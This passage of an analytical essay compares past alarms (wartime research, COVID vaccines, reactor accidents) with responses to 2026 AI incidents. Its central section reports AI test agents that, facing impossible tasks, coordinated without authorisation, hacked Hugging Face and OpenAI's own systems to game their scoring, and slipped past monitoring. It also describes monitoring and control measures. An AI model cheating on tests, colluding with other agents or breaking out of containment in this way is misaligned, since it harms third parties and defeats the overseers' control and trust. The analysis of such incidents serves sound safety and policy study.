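| 2021 and 2022 | 39% | $2.6 billion |
| 2023 | 7.4% | $500 million |
| 2024 | 1.7% | $110 million |
| 2025 | 0.5% | $35 million |

New grants in 2025 were worth about a hundredth of those in 2020. Actual spending fell more slowly, because Fleming and colleagues count a whole grant in its first year even if researchers spend it over five years. Funders also had good reasons to spend less once effective vaccines existed, and growing hostility to vaccines reduced American funding in particular. But grants for vaccines against mpox, a viral disease that spread internationally in 2022, also fell, from about $169 million in 2023 to $32 million in 2025.

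Fleming and colleagues are more worried about funding for vaccines that would work against many coronaviruses, including ones that have not yet infected people. This funding peaked at $199 million in 2022 and fell to about $26 million in 2025. The work resembles AI safety research on future systems because it protects against a danger nobody has faced yet. Governments paid for it after the alarm, but only for a few years.

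The pandemic also produced a race, mainly for vaccines. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, gave the United States early access to the vaccines it funded and did not cooperate with Chinese or Russian developers. This kind of race is less dangerous than a missile race because vaccines protect people, although poorer countries had to wait for them. An AI alarm might start a similar race to build defensive AI, but a system that could stop an expert hacker could probably also hack as well as one.

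### Whether earlier capacity decided what was possible

The wartime record mostly supports building research capacity before an alarm. James Conant, Bush's deputy, wrote that urgent research has to rely on "the basic knowledge at hand". Scientists had discovered nuclear fission before the war began, and the American radar programme depended on a device that British scientists had already developed and handed over in 1940. Projects that started from an earlier stage of development often finished too late. OSRD's main new malaria drug, chloroquine, was not ready in time for the war, and its costly attempt to make synthetic penicillin failed.

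The COVID-19 vaccines also depended on earlier research. Gross and Sampat think earlier investment in technologies such as messenger RNA was probably crucial to having vaccines within a year, when the previous record was four years. Researchers had also learned from studies of MERS how to stabilise the protein that many of the vaccines use. The SARS vaccine that Hogue abandoned might have helped, but general methods mattered most.

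A suitable agency also existed already. Congress had created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) in 2006 to help companies turn research into medical products for emergencies. BARDA was small, with authority to spend less than $3 billion between 2014 and 2018, but it could pay companies in advance and knew how to manage such contracts. By April 2021 its COVID-19 contracts were worth $26.5 billion. The much larger NIH had more trouble moving quickly. To avoid the delay of expert review, it prioritized one-year additions to existing grants, which mostly helped researchers it was already funding.

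The pandemic allows a rough comparison between two kinds of research during the same alarm. The United States had a technology, companies and an agency ready for vaccines, but no comparable body to decide which studies were needed on masks, school closures or how the virus spread. Gross and Sampat describe that other research as fragmented and sometimes chaotic, and note that many groups ran trials of the same drug, hydroxychloroquine. The comparison is imperfect because vaccines also received far more money, and questions about schools may be harder to settle.

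OSRD, by contrast, is the best evidence that a determined government can build a large research organisation from almost nothing, at least if universities and companies already employ the scientists. It began with eight staff and no precedent, and by the end of the war it had signed more than 2,500 contracts. But in its first fiscal year it spent less than 4% of what it spent in 1945. The United States was not yet at war, and a more frightened country might have moved faster. Even so, an organisation that grew at that rate would barely have started six months after the alarm, when Cook and Corlouer assumed AGI would arrive.

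### Famous alarms and slow technologies

These cases probably make alarms look more powerful than they usually are, because people remember alarms that drew a large response, as Sputnik did. Few remember the 1969 reactor accident at Lucens, Switzerland, which had no effect on worldwide reactor construction in Csereklyei's study. The most useful warnings also did not always reach the people who needed them or lead to repairs. About eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Engineers asked for a warning to every similar plant, but the message got lost in the bureaucracy. Soviet engineers had known since 1983 about a control rod fault that contributed to the Chernobyl explosion, but nobody corrected it.

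There are also very few cases. Csereklyei studied three accidents, and about four-fifths of the cancellations in Berthélemy's data come from one country. Miao and Popp had many more disasters, but people already knew that those kinds of disasters would happen again. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) warns against applying the lessons of the war too widely. OSRD had one main customer, the military, which knew what it needed and could order its own people to use what OSRD developed, while an AI safety agency would have to persuade competing companies to use its work.

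With all these technologies, people also had time to learn. Engineers took years to examine the damaged core at Three Mile Island properly and did not finish dismantling it until 1990. Meanwhile, other reactors kept running, and their operators could adopt improvements one at a time. If AGI arrives six months after its alarm, investigators may still be working out what went wrong.

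## What companies, governments and funders did after the AI incidents of 2026

The 2026 incidents involved AI itself, and companies, officials and donors had to respond, so the year is a partial test of the models. In the most serious incident, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### Warnings before July

Anthropic had warned earlier, in April, that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The warning was about the model's capabilities rather than any harm it had caused, and Altman dismissed it as marketing. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal officials check the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the companies agree. Newsday (2026) reports that less than two weeks earlier Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because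 he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead.

Anthropic was already asking for a way to slow down. In early June, Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, told CNN that AI development was like a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). By then, Claude was contributing more than 80% of the company's new code, and Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

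### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. According to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a timeline from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, which OpenAI had not intended. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for information that would help them fool the scoring. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers before Hugging Face shut out the last agents on 13 July. Neither the company nor its customers suffered major damage.

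Other agents then gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own computers, which alerted OpenAI on 19 July. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. In RAND's exercise, players' advice after an attack depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. Uncertainty about who was responsible mattered little here because the damage was small, but five days of it could matter a great deal after an attack on a power grid.

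OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its staff had missed smaller warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a team saw agents reach the internet without permission about a month before 27 June. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, engineers repaired the affected system and testing resumed. Gwern had predicted that people would respond to small failures by patching the fault and carrying on.

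Outsiders missed signs too. In May and June, OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to a little-known German programming wiki, but the edits became public only in September, when independent researchers published their evidence. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. It said the agents had carried out only harmless tasks there.

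The main events after OpenAI's disclosure were these:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | AI company employees publish the "Pacing the Frontier" letter |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three intrusions by its own models |
| 4 August | The UK government's AI Security Institute reports a similar failure in its own tests |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on its next model, Astra |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account, and two outside groups publish theirs |
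| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 12 September | The four biggest AI companies endorse a slower pace |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| November | Amodei proposes a law to govern the pace of development |
| Early December | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ask for strict limits |

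### Reasons to doubt that the incident caused all this

Nobody can observe what AI companies would have done in 2026 without the incidents. Google and xAI come closest to a comparison group, because *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the Accord's signatories as having disclosed incidents of this kind. But Google and xAI heard the same news as everyone else, so they are not a true control group.

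Some of the responses also had another cause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, required it to slow down if a model might have "critical" hacking ability. On 7 August, 17 days after taking responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out such ability in Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It said that Astra had played no part in the breach, and later stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to it (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The breach and the Astra results both gave OpenAI reason for caution within the same three weeks, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

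Companies also gain from appearing careful. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, complained that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to seek the opposite. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts.

Actions that require a company to give something up are therefore better evidence than its statements. The same is true of individuals, as in Lupia and McCubbins's model. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in early September that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger thought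 Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Neither man was advertising a product, and Coxon gave up his job.

### How much safety work OpenAI added

OpenAI's response slowed its own model development. The company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but did not publish how many or for how long.

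Its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If that work takes up a quarter of a company's computing power, monitoring takes another 5% of the total. In Gan's model, racing companies that raise their safety share from 5% to 10% of computing power lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 67.5%. They also raise capability research from 50% to 59%, because they use some of the extra protection to go faster. Monitoring is not quite the same as Gan's safety research, but the comparison suggests that even monitoring that uses this much computing power would make only a modest difference if companies kept racing.

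Much of the safety work already existed before the incident. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It had been monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. Under the thermostat argument, a funder can leave quick repairs, such as extending existing protections to more tests, until after an incident.

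Other work will take longer. In response to the July incident, OpenAI is training agents to report when a task is impossible instead of cheating, and to distrust instructions from other agents. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different, which is a problem for any safety effort based on past failures.

The most promising change in the new rules is that staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. When the alert came in June, staff could let the test continue unless they saw a reason to stop it. The change is close to Grace's idea of an alarm that people build in advance, and it should spare staff the embarrassment of stopping colleagues' work over what may be nothing.

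The Preparedness Framework was also a promise made in advance, and OpenAI acted on it when Astra's results came in. But OpenAI can change its own framework, and by 18 August it was doing so because models were approaching the limits. The company says the new version will bring its safeguards together and better suit more capable systems. No outside party enforces the framework, so the new limits may be less strict than the old ones.

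### Disclosures by other developers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and reported three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies, and later a fourth. Meta reported an incident in August. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's rate is far lower, but the two organisations ran different tests and may have counted different things.

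Some of the events reported in late July had happened earlier, and developers found them because they went back and looked, so the cluster of reports does not show that AI became more dangerous at that time. Ban and Hill saw the same pattern in improper payments.

Two of the earlier arguments can explain why companies reported so readily. Grace argues that the first admission makes the next one less embarrassing. In Ding's model, advanced companies keep quiet because a warning would reveal to rivals how far ahead they are. Once OpenAI had revealed that its agents could break into another company, Anthropic and Meta gave away less by admitting that theirs could too. Neither argument explains OpenAI's disclosure, which the company had little choice but to make because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

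Ding's model also predicts that news of a dangerous capability may lead rivals to speed up. There is no good evidence that this happened after July. If Anthropic's and Meta's models were already capable of similar intrusions, those companies had little to learn from OpenAI's news. Companies further behind had more to learn, but a decision to speed up would be hard for outsiders to detect.

To count as a warning shot in the Manifold market, an event had to make more than two major developers change direction sharply. OpenAI made roughly that kind of change for several weeks. Anthropic reviewed old tests and published the results, which was useful but a much smaller change.

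### Investigators and funders

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour, carried out the only independent investigation. OpenAI gave them six days of supervised access. They published their report on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The investigation did not cover the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and as of mid-September no independent party had described it.

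This is a small but clear example of existing research capacity helping after a warning shot. Both organisations already had people who knew how to study a misbehaving model, and no funder could have trained a new team in five weeks. A larger team might have found more in the six days of access, but it still could not have examined anything OpenAI put out of scope, so a law guaranteeing access might have been worth more than another million dollars.

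It is much harder to tell whether funders spent more because of the incident. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI was already growing fast, so a further increase after July would be hard to detect in yearly totals. Researchers would need to know when grantmakers approved each grant and what they had planned before the incident.

80,000 Hours responded by encouraging people to change careers. It wants more specialists in alignment, cybersecurity, law and auditing, and argues that the intrusion deserves more attention than it has had. This is not a neutral assessment, because 80,000 Hours works to direct people towards such problems. But its list of specialists closely resembles what a funder would have wanted to prepare beforehand.

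An alarm could also have lowered the price of AI shares before donors could sell them. Two months after the intrusion, the valuations AI companies were seeking showed little sign of this. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a value above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors either doubted the danger or expected to profit before it arrived.

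### Capability work continued

Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* reported that Altman was in Washington the week OpenAI's role became public, pressing for the quick release of the company's latest model, which had taken part in the intrusion. By the end of July he was saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. A company can want both, since it benefits from releasing its own model and from a slower race overall.

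OpenAI's slowdown was brief. It released GPT-6 Astra about a month after announcing that it would slow work on the model. Within days it reported that it had built an "automated research intern" and that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Its largest training run may have been on hold in August, but it continued developing more capable systems. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

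In a securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). Companies negotiate such contracts over many months, so the total is weak evidence of how anyone reacted to what happened in July. It does show that Anthropic was planning for continued growth while its chief executive was calling for a slower pace.

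The best measure of the speed of AI progress comes from METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). METR used data published by OpenAI to calculate that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The acceleration began before the July incident, so the incident cannot have caused it. At the new rate, two weeks bring as much progress as fourteen weeks used to. If the training that OpenAI paused was improving models at a similar rate, a company that pauses for two weeks now loses much more of its lead than it would have a year earlier, and so has more reason to keep pauses short.

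There is only weak evidence that companies were spending to get ahead of an expected freeze, like the boats that rushed to fish around the Phoenix Islands. Companies had little reason to expect a freeze while the US government was refusing to impose one, and the rewards of reaching AGI first can explain the spending on their own.

Gan's model fits OpenAI's pause better. If one of its three companies cuts capability research from 50% to 10% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only to 46%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. If all three made the same cut, the chance would fall to 52%. OpenAI's slowdown was much shorter than the model's permanent cut, so even if rivals responded as the model predicts, the effect would have been too small to notice.

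### Agreements and promises

Employees acted before their companies did. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. It later had 1,386, including those of Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and Shane Legg. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so people could sign even if they disagreed about how close the danger was. Some signatories, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, went further. Gao compared AI that rapidly improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.

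A month later more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a pledge to act together against AI-driven cyberattacks. The pledge was not binding and covered defence, not the speed of AI development. OpenAI expects that AI models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. Yudkowsky and Soares had expected arguments like this, though after much more serious disasters.

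OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in early September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they had common safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). On 12 September Amodei published an essay with the same title as the employees' letter, and Altman agreed with it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours, all four of the biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development.

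Companies would call for regulation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would race whatever the others did, and also in a trust dilemma, where each would slow down if it were confident that the others would too. The September statements therefore don't show which situation the companies are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the first description in July. If trust were the only obstacle, four public endorsements on one day should have led companies to start holding back while watching each other. The releases that followed fit a prisoner's dilemma better. They also fit Fudenberg and Koh's account of hidden progress, because slowing down requires a way to check on rivals, which the companies did not have.

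The Accord of 29 September was the closest thing to an agreement. Each company is to monitor its models' alignment and dangerous capabilities during training and use, and to prevent the models from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses it, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

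On the day they signed it, OpenAI launched a series of products designed to make its AI more independent, and the New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the intrusions. Altman also said that OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could make safety decisions confidently. That could reduce shareholder pressure on the company, though the private investors it was trying to attract also expect a return.

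Gan concludes that the Accord would not slow the race in his model, because each company would still gain as much by speeding up. The Accord's audits could reduce the danger if they made safety research more productive, but companies would then race faster, which would cancel 26% to 34% of that reduction. Regular meetings between competitors may also raise antitrust concerns. The Accord does not require signatories to publish their audits, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the companies have kept their promises.

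Amodei proposed stricter rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside them. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The evaluators would address the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The waiting period is closer to Gan's common rule because it would slow all companies at once.

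Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then appealed on the same day for strict limits. Both sides may be right about motives. A rule can protect a leading company's profits and still reduce the danger. The terms of a law would show more about its effects than companies' reasons for wanting it.

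### The White House and Congress

The Trump administration did not accept that a slower pace would be safer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early September that "we can't pause" because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". Trump also warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington.

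Bessent's position closely matches the assumption in Tan's model that a rival will go ahead whatever anyone else does. In terms of Roussel and colleagues' model, he appears to think either that the harm from losing control of superintelligence is much less than nine times the benefit of a safe win, or that losing control is less likely than the model assumes. An incident that did little damage to one company gave him no strong reason to change either estimate.

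July was not an alarm, if an alarm is something nearly all the relevant actors accept. The heads of the largest AI companies said publicly that development should slow, and each could see that the others had said so. July was perhaps a risk awareness moment for them, but not for the administration, which is the actor best able to bind all the American companies at once.

The government's main tool for checking new models was also hard for outsiders to assess, because officials kept the framework behind the June executive order confidential. On 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Critics need to see what a government tests for before they can raise the alarm about it testing for the wrong things.

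Congress behaved much as McCubbins and Schwartz would have expected. In August, 30 House Democrats led by Casar sent OpenAI 23 questions. Casar called the answers insufficient and demanded fuller ones by 15 September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation on 10 September and called OpenAI's decision to continue testing in a compromised environment "reckless". A single legislator can start such inquiries quickly and take the credit, whereas passing a law requires majorities in both chambers and usually the president's agreement.

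The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. It has not become law. Bullis (2026) notes in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had already introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals were present, but a favorable political mood was missing, at least in the White House.

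Agencies that already had the power to act moved sooner. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). This supports Chatham House's claim that crises more often activate existing mechanisms than create new ones. It also fits Leicht's worry about rules that address the wrong problem. The commission can investigate whether a company misled its customers about safety, but Hugging Face was a victim of OpenAI's agents rather than a customer, and consumer protection law does not settle how fast anyone should develop AI.

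### China and public opinion

Officials gave too little support for the argument that China would not pause. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. The proposal was mainly about governance and sharing the technology, so it is weak evidence that China would accept a limit on the speed of AI development, but it suggests that the Chinese government would discuss common rules. An American offer to slow down if China did the same would be a much better test.

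Security experts gave Bessent's view some support when they told Axios that openly available models, especially Chinese ones, would be able to repeat the Hugging Face intrusion within months. If they are right, an American pause alone would not prevent such attacks. But if the United States and China both expect their systems to escape control, they share an interest in preventing it. The players in RAND's exercise concluded this after learning that AI agents had killed people in the scenario, whereas the real intrusion killed nobody.

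Voters' views changed less than company heads' did. In a YouGov poll that 80,000 Hours dates to 14 September, half of Americans were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. The figure was 46% when YouGov asked about the same fear in April 2023, soon after ChatGPT brought AI to wide attention. That rise of about four points is barely larger than the usual margin of error, and because it spans more than three years, it cannot show how opinion changed in the summer of 2026. The incident may have made people who were already worried feel more strongly, which this question would not detect. A politician deciding whether to act would have learned more from a survey of the same people before and after July on how much AI would affect their vote.
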